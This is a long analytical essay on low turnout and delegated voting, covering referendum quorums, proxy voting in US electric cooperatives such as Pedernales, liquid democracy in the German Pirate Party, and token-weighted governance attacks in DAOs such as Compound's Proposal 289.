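| Hamburg, climate law, 2025 | No | 43.7% | 53.2% | 23.2% | 20% | Passed |
| Switzerland, electronic identity, 2025 | No | 49.6% | 50.4% | just under 25% | None | Passed |

*Volksentscheid Berlin 2030 Klimaneutral* (Landeswahlleiter Berlin, 2023) reports that the yes side won 50.9% in Berlin's climate vote, the same share as in Hamburg ten years earlier. Hamburg's vote passed and Berlin's failed because about twice as large a share of the electorate voted in Hamburg. The level of the quorum is also somewhat arbitrary. The 304,063 yes votes recorded in *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Volksentscheide* (Statistikamt Nord, 2025) were enough to pass Hamburg's climate law but would have missed a 25% quorum.

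Opponents seem to have stayed at home in Berlin's water vote, where only 11,590 people voted no. But many people evidently vote without working out whether they need to. In 2009, 366,721 Berliners voted against a proposal on religious education that would have failed without any no votes, because its 345,004 yes votes came to only 14.1% of the electorate.

Hamburg tries to deal with this problem by using a different quorum on election days. A proposal then needs as many yes votes as a majority of the city's votes for parties that win seats in the parliament being elected, so the quorum rises with turnout. In its flyer, the Piratenpartei expected this to require about 500,000 yes votes in 2013. About 440,000 were enough, partly because the liberal FDP and the new AfD narrowly failed to enter the federal parliament, so their votes did not count towards the quorum. This rule is hard to defend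 because it makes the ownership of a grid depend on how two unrelated parties fare.

Hamburg's constitutional court rejected a campaign's attempt to lower the requirement to about 13% of the electorate, holding that this would violate the principle of majority rule (Hamburgisches Verfassungsgericht, 2016). But parliaments face no such requirement, and nobody treats staying away from a parliamentary election as a vote to leave the seats empty. In the Berlin debate, Stefanie Remlinger of the Greens asked Wowereit whether he was equally sure why people stayed away from parliamentary elections.

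### Swiss and American votes without a quorum

Switzerland has voted twice on who should run an electronic identity system, which citizens would use to prove who they are online and in person. In March 2021 about 64% of voters, on a turnout of about 51%, rejected a law that would have let private companies issue the identities. Le News' *Swiss voters back digital IDs and homeowner tax reform* (2025) reports that many feared these companies would hold citizens' data. The government then proposed a free, optional identity issued by the state, which passed on 28 September 2025 with 50.39% of the vote on a turnout of 49.55%, according to the Swiss federal government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025).

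The law needed only a majority of the votes cast. Berlin's approval quorum would have narrowly blocked it, as would a 50% participation quorum. Without a quorum, opponents had no reason to stay at home, and the government got a usable result both times, including one it did not want.

Timing still matters when a referendum has no quorum, because a second question on the ballot can change who votes on the first, even when total turnout is unremarkable. Polls had predicted a clear yes to the Swiss identity law, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss voters set to abolish rental tax*. But the Swiss voted the same day on abolishing a tax on homeowners, and the prospect of lower taxes brought out conservative rural voters. Swissinfo's *Five lessons from Swiss voters’ acceptance of e-ID* concludes that these voters nearly defeated the identity law.

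In April 2026 voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a town of 12,000, passed a citizens' proposal requiring voter approval for any new tax district worth more than $10 million. Cities use these districts to pay for a development out of the extra property tax it brings in. The proposal came after local officials had approved a $15 billion data centre campus planned by OpenAI and Oracle, as Bisnow reported, and residents had tried and failed to remove the mayor. The vote was about 2,710 to 1,371, with a turnout of nearly 51% of registered voters, according to the unofficial results in Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026).

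About 34% of registered voters voted yes, enough to meet any of the percentage quorums above. The vote was held on the day of Wisconsin's spring election, which probably raised turnout. Residents gained a veto over public money for the next data centre campus, but they gained no share in the approved one and did not stop it.

### Compulsory voting in Vaud

Another way to deal with absent voters is to fine them. The Swiss canton of Vaud did this for federal referendums from the mid-1920s until 1948. If Vaud and cantons without such a law had similar trends before it took effect, a gap that opened when the law began and closed when it ended was probably due to the law.

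A compulsory voting law in the canton of Vaud raised turnout in federal referendums by 30 percentage points, according to *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2018), which covers 1900 to 1970. Prepaid postage and internet voting raised turnout by only a few points elsewhere. The effect of the law disappeared soon after Vaud abolished it, so more than two decades of compulsory voting had apparently not created a habit.

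The law also raised support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 percentage points, according to an earlier article by Bechtel and colleagues, *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* (2016). They attribute this to the threat of a fine, which brought out people on low incomes, who gain most from redistribution.

A twenty-point rise in support must be close to the limit of what is possible. Suppose half the electorate votes voluntarily and 30% of those voters back a left-wing proposal. If compulsory voting brings in another 30% of the electorate, 83% of the new voters must back the proposal for support to reach 50%. That is believable for an unusually popular pension or tax measure, but it cannot have been typical.

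*If voting were mandatory, the U.S. would shift to the left. Discuss* argues that the steady shift to the left is hard to reconcile with reluctant voters ticking boxes at random. The same example supports this argument, at least for the largest effects. If the new voters had chosen by coin toss, support would have risen from 30% to 37.5%, well short of 50%. So the people who stayed away in Vaud seem to have wanted something different from those who voted, though the evidence comes from one canton in the first half of the twentieth century.

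The main objection in principle to compulsory voting is that a right to vote includes a right not to. Some people abstain because they reject both options, and others because they think it wrong to decide a question they don't understand. Allowing blank ballots partly answers this objection, because voters must then take part but need not choose. They still have to give up their time or face a penalty. A flat fine is also hardest on the poor, which may be why it worked so well in Vaud.

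A fine for not voting penalizes people who stay at home but does not make it easier to learn about the question. It can therefore bring in uninformed voters, who may follow whichever side advertises more. Enforcing it also requires an accurate register, a way to judge excuses and the means to collect small sums from thousands of people. A canton can manage that, but a company with shareholders in fifty countries mostly cannot, and an online network may not even know who its members are. Companies and networks could instead withhold dividends or other benefits from owners who do not vote, but many owners would then tick any box to receive them.

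## Electric cooperatives in the United States: owners who rarely vote

About 42 million Americans get their power from electric cooperatives, which are non-profit utilities owned by their customers. The customers elect the directors, but in most cooperatives fewer than a tenth of customers vote. Some boards have used absent customers' proxy votes to stay in office.

### How farmers came to own utilities

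In the early 1930s, electricity reached about 90% of urban areas in the US but only 10% of rural communities, according to *Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018). Private companies saw too little profit in running wires to scattered farms. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made cheap loans to farmers who formed cooperatives. *Re-Member-ing the Electric Cooperative* (Farrell, Grimley and Stumo-Langer, 2016) reports that there were 800 cooperatives within six years.

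Each member has one vote, regardless of how much electricity they use. The cooperative credits any surplus to its members' accounts. In 2008 these accounts held more than $30 billion nationally, or about $1,800 per customer, according to opening statements at the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Hearing on Governance and Financial Accountability of Rural Electric Cooperatives* (2008). Members typically elect directors at an annual meeting. A committee appointed by the board usually picks the candidates, and anyone it passes over needs a petition to get on the ballot.

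Smith (2026) explains in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* that most states either have no power over cooperatives' prices or let each cooperative choose whether to accept regulation. These states expect the members to supervise the board. Jeter and colleagues argue that this failed from the start because members had little to gain from supervising it. An investor in a listed company can buy 5% of the votes and press for changes, but nobody can buy up votes in a cooperative. Unhappy members also cannot sell their shares, and most have no other supplier to switch to.

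### Who votes

*Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), the most widely cited count of turnout, found that more than 70% of cooperatives had turnout below 10%. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local ownership, based the count on US Department of Agriculture voting data for 2006 to 2011. Smith still relied on this finding in 2026, so there is probably no newer national count.

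Turnout was often below 5% in cooperatives around large cities, but typically 20% to 30% in small, remote ones. Some members don't know they are owners. Cleotra Tanner, a lifelong resident of a small Mississippi town, told Lambright-Haynes that he had never heard about his cooperative's board elections.

Voting can also be inconvenient. Middle Georgia EMC serves seven counties but holds its election at one church for an hour and a half midweek. In Montana, a losing candidate complained in Public News Service's *Biggest Hurdle for MT Electric Co-Ops?* (2019) that members had to vote in person on a Friday afternoon in late October.

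Citizens Electric in Missouri regularly had turnout above 90%, more than double that of any other cooperative in the institute's data. The institute thinks proxies may explain this. If a member who has signed a proxy does not return a ballot, a committee appointed by the board votes for them. The proxy lasts until the member revokes it, so someone who signed one years ago still counts as a voter in every election.

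### What a board can do with proxies

In 2009 Randy Wilson, a folk musician, ran for the board of Jackson Energy in Kentucky. He collected more than 500 signatures to become the first person to challenge a sitting director in the cooperative's 71 years. The cooperative had gathered hundreds of proxies from absent members and gave them to members at the meeting to vote as they saw fit. The institute took this to mean voting for the incumbent. Wilson lost by 740 votes to 151. Without the proxies the result would have been closer, though he might still have lost.

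Suppose a cooperative has 100,000 members, of whom 4,000 vote in person and 6,000 sign proxies to the board. Turnout is 10%, which is higher than at most cooperatives. The board holds 60% of the votes, so it wins even if all 4,000 in-person voters support the challenger. By the threshold formula, the board loses only if about 6.4% of the other 94,000 members vote against it.

More generally, let N members vote in person and let a share p of them support the challenger. The board gets the remaining votes in the room plus its 6,000 proxies, so the challenger wins when

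pN > (1 − p)N + 6,000

which gives

N > 6,000/(2p − 1)

| Challenger's support in the room | In-person voters needed | Compared with the usual 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | more than 6,000 | 1.5 times |
| 75% | more than 12,000 | 3 times |
| 60% | more than 30,000 | 7.5 times |

A challenger with 60% support would win at the usual attendance if there were no proxies. Because the board holds proxies, the challenger has to bring more members to the meeting or win over members who have signed. A challenger with 75% of the usual 4,000 voters has 3,000 votes against the board's 7,000, so more than 2,000 signers would have to revoke their proxies and vote for the challenger. The challenger would first have to find out who signed, and the board holds the forms.

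Some of the 6,000 would presumably have voted for the incumbents anyway, but we can't tell how many because the form only lets them assign their votes to the board.

Low attendance may not help the challenger either. If a meeting misses its quorum, no election takes place and the sitting directors typically stay on, so staying at home favours the existing arrangement, as in Berlin.

Jeter and colleagues write that cooperatives generally did not permit proxies, which in effect disenfranchised members who missed the meeting. Smith replies that postal ballots solve the same problem and let members choose the candidate themselves. Smith's argument is stronger, since posting a ballot takes no more effort than posting a proxy.

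### The revolt at Pedernales

Pedernales Electric Cooperative, in the hill country west of Austin, Texas, is the largest in the United States. For years its board appointed a committee that nominated one candidate for each seat, almost always the incumbent, according to Hays Free Press. The committee also voted on behalf of absent members. Some directors served up to forty years.

The institute traces the revolt to a member who wanted to put solar panels on his roof and could not get the directors' names. Other members then sued the cooperative over its elections, the directors' pay and its failure to return profits. More than 600 people attended the 2007 annual meeting, many of them to protest. But according to The Austin Chronicle, the cooperative had received over 37,000 proxies by post, and two challengers lost, as everyone had expected. Members also objected to the cooperative's reserve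 of more than $200 million, which the board said it needed to absorb an expected rise in wholesale prices.

The lawsuit forced the cooperative to disclose its records, which the election could not do. The general manager, Bennie Fuelberg, had received over $1 million in 2007. The House committee heard that he and the board had spent $700,000 in five years on luxury hotels, expensive restaurants, chocolates and concert tickets. Under pressure from the press and state legislators, Pedernales abolished proxy voting and began requiring candidates to collect 50 members' signatures instead of a committee's approval.

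In the first open election, in June 2008, members with more than one electricity meter had extra votes. The cooperative's books counted each of its 222,524 meters as a member, and 47 organisations controlled 99 or more each, according to a newspaper article reproduced by From This Desk (2008). Hays County Roundup (2008) reported that three days before voting closed, members had returned 22,247 ballots carrying 30,284 votes. At least 27% of the votes were therefore for additional meters. The board changed the rule on votes per member the following January.

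Replacing the old directors took two more years. In January 2009, a month after outside investigators criticised a decade of wasteful spending, a motion to remove R.B. Felps as president of the board failed by four votes to three (Hays County Roundup, 2009). Felps and one other director, the last of the old board, did not stand again, and newcomers took their seats in 2010 (Rollins, 2010). The scandal eventually led to several prison sentences.

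| Pedernales vote | Votes | Electorate | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, annual meeting | about 600 people present, over 37,000 proxies | 213,000 members | about 18% |
| 2008, first open election, three days before the close | 30,284 | 222,524 meters | 13.6% |
| 2014, whether to elect directors by district | 17,176 | over 250,000 customers | under 7% |
| 2017, two districts | 6,201 | 71,095 | 8.7% |
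| 2019, two districts | 10,755 | 73,268 | 14.7% |

Although turnout may well have fallen when the members gained real power, more than 22,000 of them chose a candidate themselves in 2008. The 2007 turnout figure consists almost entirely of proxies, and the people who sent them had no say in how the committee used them.

Members of Tri-County Electric Cooperative in South Carolina acted faster, voting to remove their board in 2018, within months of a newspaper's report on how much the directors were paying themselves. Members at Pedernales had no such power. Carlos Higgins, a member since 1974, told Congress in *Reform at the Pedernales Electric Co-op (PEC)* (2008) that the bylaws gave all authority to the board, which could still legally cancel every reform. He wanted members to be able to remove directors and amend the bylaws, with safeguards against a small group seizing control.

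### Absence as a vote of confidence

Directors often say that members stay away because they are satisfied. In the 1990s the general manager of Delta EPA, a Southern cooperative accused of excluding Black members, called low attendance "a vote of confidence in the board", according to Southern Changes' *A Question of Power*. Excluding members would also have kept attendance low.

Better evidence for this defence comes from Kauai, in Hawaii, where turnout has ranged from the low 20s to 43%. Jan TenBruggencate, the chair of the island's cooperative, said that turnout rises when prices are too high or an issue is contentious. If so, some members who don't usually vote are following the cooperative's affairs and will vote when they have a reason. He did not claim that the other non-voters were happy, and suggested that some might feel powerless or unable to judge the candidates.

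Higgins fits the defence up to a point. He and his wife had been "completely satisfied with the service" for 34 years, so they saw no reason to look into anything else. Although the service was good, they were wrong about the board. Good service is weak evidence of honest management, because directors can take a lot of money in total while taking very little from each member. The $700,000 spent on hotels and other luxuries came to about $3.30 per member over five years, or 66 cents a year, which is too little for anyone to notice on an electricity bill.

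The lawsuit, by contrast, cost about $4 million, according to Higgins. A few people took on the work and the risk for more than 200,000 others, which was Olson's free-rider problem again.

Members can therefore return to voting after a scandal, but they may be decades late. Fuelberg had worked at Pedernales for 30 years by 2007, and the investigators found problems throughout the ten years they examined. It is harder to say how long misuse usually lasts, since we only know about the cases that somebody exposed. Where misuse costs each member little and the records are closed, there is no obvious reason for it to end by itself.

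Jeter and colleagues doubt that members will ever supervise boards well. They propose letting other companies take over badly run cooperatives, or having a stronger federal regulator supervise the boards instead. The threat of a takeover would discipline directors even if nobody voted, but an actual takeover could end the customers' ownership of the utility.

### Postal ballots, open nominations and limits on proxies

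Postal and online voting reach people who would not attend a meeting. At Pedernales in 2019, 6,287 members voted by post, 4,444 online and only 24 in person, according to The Highlander's *Oakley, Powers re-elected to PEC board*. Even the angry meeting of 2007 drew only about 600 people. But most members still do not vote. Turnout was 8.7% in 2017, which a representative of the firm that collected the votes called "a very good voting percentage" for a cooperative (Community Impact, 2017).

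Kauai's cooperative also lets members vote by phone, publishes an election guide and posts candidates' campaign videos online. Its average turnout of 31% was among the highest in the country. High electricity prices and the island's small size probably raised turnout too.

Open nominations matter because turnout cannot change the result when there is only one candidate. The number of signatures a candidate needs to get on the ballot by petition varies from 15 at St. Croix Electric to 250 at Shenandoah Valley Electric. Some cooperatives reject candidates over their credit record or let the board's committee veto any candidate. At Middle Georgia EMC, all three directors up for election in 2025 were unopposed. In one Pedernales district in 2019, the incumbent beat three challengers by 55 votes.

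Jackson Energy banned proxies soon after Wilson's defeat, and in 2013 a newcomer beat a sitting director there. This is only one case, but one would expect challengers to do better without proxies. State legislators have found it harder to impose such changes. A 2009 Texas bill would have barred the board of any cooperative with more than 170,000 members from casting members' proxies in director elections. Only Pedernales was that large. Farrell and colleagues report that Colorado passed a law to make cooperatives more democratic in 2010, while the Texas effort failed after heavy lobbying by the cooperatives.

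None of these reforms stops an active minority from winning. After the 2009 election, a critic on the blog Eye on Williamson complained that four of the seven Pedernales directors owed their seats to one campaign group and were delaying the bylaw changes they had promised. Hays Free Press (2015) reported that two candidates won seats that year with heavy support from an outside group whose officers represented corporate energy interests. The group wanted to open the cooperative's territory to private power suppliers. Both groups benefited from low turnout, but unlike the old board, they had to persuade members to vote for their candidates.

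## Transferable delegation: the German Pirate Party and the Compound protocol

Members of Pedernales who signed a proxy handed their votes to a committee that the board had chosen. Liquid democracy is meant to make delegation safer by letting voters pick their own delegates, see how those delegates vote and take back their votes at any time. The German Pirate Party ran the best-documented trial, with one vote per member. Compound, a blockchain lending service, uses a similar system, but anyone can buy votes.

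### How the votes move

In a liquid democracy, every question goes to all members, and each can vote, delegate or do nothing. *Votiverse* (Macrini, 2026) describes typical rules, which Macrini wrote for his own software. A member can delegate every question, one topic or a single decision, and the narrowest delegation takes priority. If a member delegates all her votes to a friend and her votes on finance to an accountant, the accountant votes for her on the budget.

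Delegates can pass on the votes they hold. Suppose Ana gives her votes on energy to Ben, and Ben gives his to Chloe. If only Chloe votes, her vote counts three times. If Ben votes too, his vote counts twice, for himself and Ana, and Chloe's counts once. Ana can also vote herself without cancelling her delegation, and then neither Ben nor Chloe casts her vote. If Chloe had delegated to Ana, forming a loop, and none of the three voted, Votiverse would count all of them as abstaining.

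The idea of passing votes along dates to 1884, when Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed that candidates could transfer votes to one another. Software made transferable delegation practical for a large membership. It usually means giving up the secret ballot, since voters can only supervise delegates whose votes are public.

### Super-voters in the Pirate Party

The Pirate Party, which campaigned for free access to information and looser copyright law, adopted a platform called LiquidFeedback in 2010. Members used it to propose and vote on party positions, and the party treated the results as a survey of opinion. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed daily copies of the platform's database from August 2010 to November 2013.

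The platform's 13,836 registered users made 14,964 delegations and cast 499,009 individual votes on 6,517 proposals, an average of only 77 votes per proposal. Half of all voters took part in eight votes or fewer. Not everyone belonged for the whole period, but direct participation was clearly low even among people who had joined a party devoted to it.

Most users received no delegations, and only 38 ever held more than 100. The inequality grew over time. At first, small groups of members delegated to each other, but later many members delegated to a few "super-voters". One of these, a linguistics professor, held so many votes that his vote "was like a decree", according to a Der Spiegel article quoted in Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*. After the party began arguing about whether super-voters were democratic, many users stopped taking part.

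Members chose delegates mainly for reasons other than their opinions. Before a delegation, a member and their future delegate had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for any two members picked at random. Delegates were more active than other users, so members may have chosen them because they were visible and took part regularly.

Kling and colleagues then recounted every vote without the delegations, and the result stayed the same in 84.9% of cases. On average, delegates reversed the result in about one in three of the votes they had the power to decide. Members who held many delegations sided with the majority more often than ordinary members did.

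The study seems too generous in concluding that super-voters used their power wisely, perhaps because everyone could see their votes and withdraw support. Delegations changed about 15% of results, or close to a thousand proposals, and delegates who agreed with the majority of active members did not necessarily serve the absent ones. As members gained experience, the share of proposals they approved in person fell from 80% to below 50%, but with delegated votes included it settled at about 70%. Since proposals typically needed two thirds to pass, the study credits delegates with preventing deadlock. But they may equally have been passing proposals that experienced members had learned to distrust.

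### How delegation can make a group less accurate

Supporters of liquid democracy expect it to produce better decisions because votes move from less informed people to better informed ones. But delegation can fail to improve decisions even if every voter picks a delegate who knows more.

Suppose a question has a right answer, and 101 voters each have a 60% chance of finding it. If they judge independently, their mistakes partly cancel out, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If they all delegate to one person who is right 70% of the time, the group is right only 70% of the time, even though each vote has moved to a better judge.

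The damage begins long before everyone delegates. In the table, one of the 101 voters is the expert, who is right 70% of the time, and the other 100 are each right 60% of the time.

| Votes delegated to the expert | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 50 or more | 70% |

One delegation is best here, but it improves the group's chances by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In theory, votes should be weighted in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. By that measure, the expert should have about twice the weight of an ordinary voter, but twenty delegations give the expert 21 times as much.

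Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, in *Liquid Democracy*, prove a more general result. They call a delegation rule local if each voter decides using only what they know about the people around them. They define the gain from a rule as

gain = P(the group is right with delegation) − P(the group is right when all vote)

and ask for two things. The rule must do no harm, meaning that any loss shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. It must also have a positive gain, meaning that it helps by a fixed amount in at least some large electorates. No local rule can satisfy both, even if people only ever delegate to someone more competent.

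The proof builds on a simple case in which everyone knows one central person, who is right 80% of the time, while the rest are right two thirds of the time. With a large electorate, direct voting is almost certain to produce the right answer, but if everyone delegates to the central person, the group is wrong one time in five. A more cautious rule doesn't solve this, because any rule that ever helps must sometimes have a voter delegate when surrounded by a certain mix of neighbours. One can then construct a huge electorate in which thousands of voters see that same mix and send their votes to the same few people, each acting sensibly but unable to see how many others are doing the same.

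A central authority that caps the votes each delegate receives can avoid the problem, as long as no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong. The cap has to rise more slowly than the square root of log n, where n is the number of voters. For a million voters, that square root is less than four. This suggests that a safe cap may be very strict, although the theorem applies as n grows without limit and does not give a specific cap for a million voters.

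Halpern and colleagues show that delegation can also succeed without a cap if the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, and if delegation raises the average competence behind each vote by a fixed amount. Both conditions hold, for example, if each voter delegates with a fixed probability and chooses from the whole electorate with only a mild preference for competent people.

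These two results differ mainly in their assumptions about how people choose delegates. Votes stay spread out when people choose independently from a wide field, but become concentrated when people follow a well-known name. The Pirate Party's record looks more like the second pattern, which is a reason to doubt that liquid democracy corrects itself in practice.

The case for direct voting also depends on voters making independent mistakes. Suppose a misleading news story appears one time in four and lowers every voter's chance of being right from two thirds to 40%. Each voter is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority of 101 voters is right only about three times in four. Delegating to the 70% expert therefore reduces accuracy much less than it would if mistakes were independent. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) applies the same tests of harm and gain to correlated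 votes.

### Two experiments on delegating and abstaining

Abstention also shifts weight to better-informed voters, without concentrating it among a few people. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) compare abstention with delegation and with universal voting. They prove that in a finite group with at least two non-experts, some pattern of delegation always beats universal voting. Abstention does not always improve on universal voting. Unlike in the model of Kahng and colleagues, voters know the size of the group and adjust how much they delegate accordingly.

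In the first experiment, groups of five had one expert and groups of fifteen had three. Experts received a hint that was right 70% of the time. Non-experts received hints that were right between 50% and 70% of the time, and each knew the quality of their own hint. Under the theory, about 22% of non-experts in the small groups and 16% in the large ones should delegate. The potential improvement was small, from 71.7% to 73.1% in the small groups and from 83.2% to 84.3% in the large ones.

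Participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. Delegation did worse than universal voting in three of four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers then drew more than 100,000 simulated samples from the data and looked at the cases where the voting rules gave different answers. Universal voting was right more than two thirds of the time when it disagreed with delegation, but only slightly more than a third of the time when it disagreed with abstention.

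The second experiment removed the exact probabilities. Participants online watched moving dots for one second and judged whether some of them were drifting left or right. They could delegate to people whose recent scores were in the top fifth. They again delegated too much. Universal voting did best, followed closely by abstention, and delegation did worst.

The mistake is easy to make. A participant whose hint is 55% accurate compares it with the expert's 70% and delegates, which would be correct if nobody else were voting. Delegating does harm only when many others reason the same way.

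These experiments apply only partly to absent owners. Universal voting is hardly an option when most members stay away, so the realistic alternative to delegation is voluntary voting, which did well in the experiments. But participants lost nothing by abstaining because they all wanted the same outcome, while absent owners often want something different from those who vote.

In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) simulated that situation using real ballots from Aarau, a Swiss town where residents voted on how to spend part of the public budget. They took 222 voters who had also answered a survey and removed the less expert half. Four of the sixteen winning projects changed, and a free clothes exchange and a boule project lost their funding. The researchers then let the missing voters delegate to experts who resembled them. This made the result slightly less like the full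 vote, because the experts were older and gave those two projects few points.

When each delegate instead cast the average ballot of the people they represented, both projects won in every run. But the delegate would have to know what those people wanted, and finding that out takes nearly as much of those people's time as voting would. Delegating to someone better informed therefore adds an absent person's vote to the count, but that vote may not reflect the person's views.

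### Proposal 289

Compound is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain through which people lend and borrow digital currencies without a bank. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on its rules and on how to spend its reserves. Together they form a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Each of the ten million tokens carries one vote, which counts only once the holder has assigned it to someone, possibly themselves.

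Compound's delegates cannot pass votes on, so the system implements only part of liquid democracy. It also fixes each account's votes when voting opens, so an owner who dislikes what a delegate is about to do can take the votes back only for later proposals. This gives owners less control than Votiverse, where Ana could step in at any time before voting closed.

In July 2024, a group of investors known as the Golden Boys proposed that the DAO move 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, into goldCOMP, a vault they ran. The group, led by a large token holder known as Humpy, said the vault would earn income for COMP holders, whose tokens paid none. Proposal 289 was their third attempt. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, which advised Compound on security, had warned that the group was gathering votes to take control of the money.

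Voting closed on Sunday 28 July. According to reports at the time, the proposal won by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Turnout was about 13% of all tokens, or somewhat higher excluding those that Compound had not yet distributed, which nobody could vote. The winning side held less than 7% of all tokens. Compound required at least 400,000 yes votes, or 4% of all tokens, and the bloc met that quorum without outside support.

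Compound's software waits two days before it carries out a decision, and in that time the two sides made a deal. Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal, and people working on Compound's growth put forward a plan to pay 30% of its reserves each year to holders who locked up their tokens. That plan needed a separate vote. The $24 million stayed where it was, but the bloc had used its victory to put its main demand, income for token holders, on the agenda.

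Critics called the vote an attack. Its defenders could answer that the group had followed every rule and that its opponents had the same opportunity to vote. Both descriptions are accurate, which suggests that the rules were at fault. A company planning to give a large sum to one of its shareholders would usually face conflict-of-interest rules and might need the other shareholders' approval, but Compound's software counted the votes of the people who would control the money the same way as everyone else's.

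### What changes when votes are for sale

Under token-weighted voting, unlike in an electric cooperative, money buys votes directly, and low turnout makes control cheaper. At July 2024 prices, the winning side's tokens were worth about $33 million, but a buyer could resell them after the vote. If the price had fallen by 10% by then, the buyer would lose $3.3 million, far less than the $24 million at stake.

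The absent owners had little reason to resist. Even if the whole sum had disappeared, they would have lost only about $2.40 per token. Someone with 100 tokens, worth $4,800, would have lost $240, and their votes would have closed about one five-hundredth of the gap.

A buyer may not need to own the tokens for long. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in digital currencies for the length of a single transaction and used them to vote through a proposal that emptied the reserves of Beanstalk, another blockchain project. The attacker repaid the loan, and Beanstalk lost about $180 million. Setting voting power before the vote begins, as Compound does, defeats a loan that lasts only seconds but does not stop someone from borrowing for a week.

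Companies that hold tokens for their customers can also vote with those tokens. In 2020 several cryptocurrency exchanges used coins that customers had deposited to help vote out the elected operators of the Steem blockchain in a hostile takeover. The customers still owned the coins, but most did not know they were being used to vote.

People can now buy votes on open markets without buying the tokens behind them. Li and Pournaras note that buyers can pay for delegated votes on individual proposals at Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. In April 2025 one buyer reportedly paid 5 ether, roughly $10,000, for the use of 19.3 million Arbitrum votes in a committee election. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid around 0.15% of their price. Downs's argument about voting explains the low price, since a single vote is worth almost nothing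 to its holder. But a buyer who collects millions of votes can decide the result.

### Turnout and concentration since 2025

The larger DAOs still get few votes even on major decisions. In December 2025, token holders of Uniswap, a currency exchange, voted on a plan to start collecting fees and destroy 100 million tokens, one of the most important decisions in its history. Holders cast about 125 million tokens in favour and 742 against. Turnout was about 12.5% of the one billion tokens, close to Compound's. The low turnout partly reflects consent, since many holders had no reason to vote when opposition was so weak.

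The same month, token holders of Aave, a lending service like Compound, voted on whether they or the company that builds its software should control the Aave brand. The proposal to give token holders control failed, with about 55% of votes against, 41% abstaining and under 4% in favour. Partway through the vote, three accounts had reportedly cast more than 58% of the votes so far. When votes are that concentrated, total turnout is a poor measure of how many people took part.

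Delegates also often fail to vote. Li and Pournaras cite a finding that delegates in eighteen DAOs voted on only about a third of proposals on average. When a delegate doesn't vote, the votes delegated to them aren't cast, though some of the owners would have voted themselves if they had known. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that voting power could become even more concentrated if many people delegate to the same AI system.

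### Delays, vetoes, caps and expiry dates

Compound's two-day delay saved the $24 million, at least temporarily. A delay gives losing owners time to sell, withdraw their deposits or organise a reply, but it can't stop a decision unless somebody has the power or bargaining position to do so before the time runs out. It also holds up urgent software repairs, and attackers need much less than two days to exploit a known flaw.

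A small elected committee could be given a veto over proposals it considers fraudulent. Like any trustee body, it might protect itself or its friends. That risk is smaller if the committee can block decisions but not spend money or pass rules, and if its mandate ends after a fixed term. A veto would have suited Proposal 289 well, since leaving the money in place for another month would have done the owners little harm.

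Caps on delegation work only where the organisation knows who its members are, as a political party or a cooperative does. If a DAO limited each delegate to fifty votes, a delegate could open a second account in minutes and collect another fifty. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz and colleagues, 2018) suggests a gentler method, in which members name several people they would accept and the system picks among them so that the most powerful delegate holds as few votes as possible. People can easily cheat this method with false identities too, but in a party it would have reduced the power of people like the linguistics professor without forbidding anyone to choose him.

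Delegations with an expiry date would deal with owners who signed once and forgot. LiquidFeedback's developers later let organisations remove inactive users automatically. In a party or cooperative this is probably a good rule, since it stops delegates and boards from relying on old signatures. In a DAO, however, forgotten delegations to honest delegates count against a raider, so when they lapse, the raider needs fewer tokens to win. If a fifth of the votes against Proposal 289 had expired beforehand, the bloc could have won with about 175,000 fewer tokens.

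### Sealed delegation

Li and Pournaras propose hiding delegations until voting ends. Each voter submits an encrypted instruction containing a ranked list of delegates and, optionally, their own fallback ballot. A committee holds pieces of the keys and releases them after the deadline, so anyone can then decrypt the instructions and check the count. Each vote goes to the highest-ranked delegate who has voted. If none has, the fallback ballot counts.

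Hiding the delegations is meant to prevent herding, in which people choose a delegate because others already have. In the simulated Aarau vote, the most popular delegate received 14% of delegations when choices were hidden and 64% when voters could see them and strongly favoured popular names. Nobody has measured how strong herding is in real delegation, so for the second figure the researchers assumed a value from the upper end of the range found in other online networks.

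They also tested what happens if the 30% of delegates with the most votes fail to take part. The table shows the share of all ballots lost in the Aarau simulation.

| Instruction given by the voter | Ballots lost |
|---|---|
| One delegate | 30.2% |
| Ranked delegates | 20.8% |
| Ranked delegates and a fallback ballot | 2.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the fallback ballot. This is largely a result of how votes are counted, since only the failed delegates' own votes are then lost. To get the full benefit, everyone who delegates must also fill in a ballot, the work delegation was supposed to save them. A list of backup delegates also helps and takes much less effort.

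Sealing protects less well against bribery, because the system publishes every instruction after the deadline and a buyer could promise to pay then. Before the deadline, a voter can show a buyer one encrypted instruction and later replace it, and the buyer cannot tell which version the voter kept. Keeping instructions permanently secret would prevent buyers from waiting for publication, but outsiders could no longer fully check the count.

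Secrecy would also have helped the Golden Boys. Lewellen could warn Compound's owners because the growing bloc was visible on the blockchain, and more than 600,000 votes were cast against it. If delegations had been secret, opponents would have learned the bloc's size only after the count. Hiding delegations therefore seems better suited to parties and cooperatives, where the main danger is a popular delegate, than to organisations whose votes are for sale.

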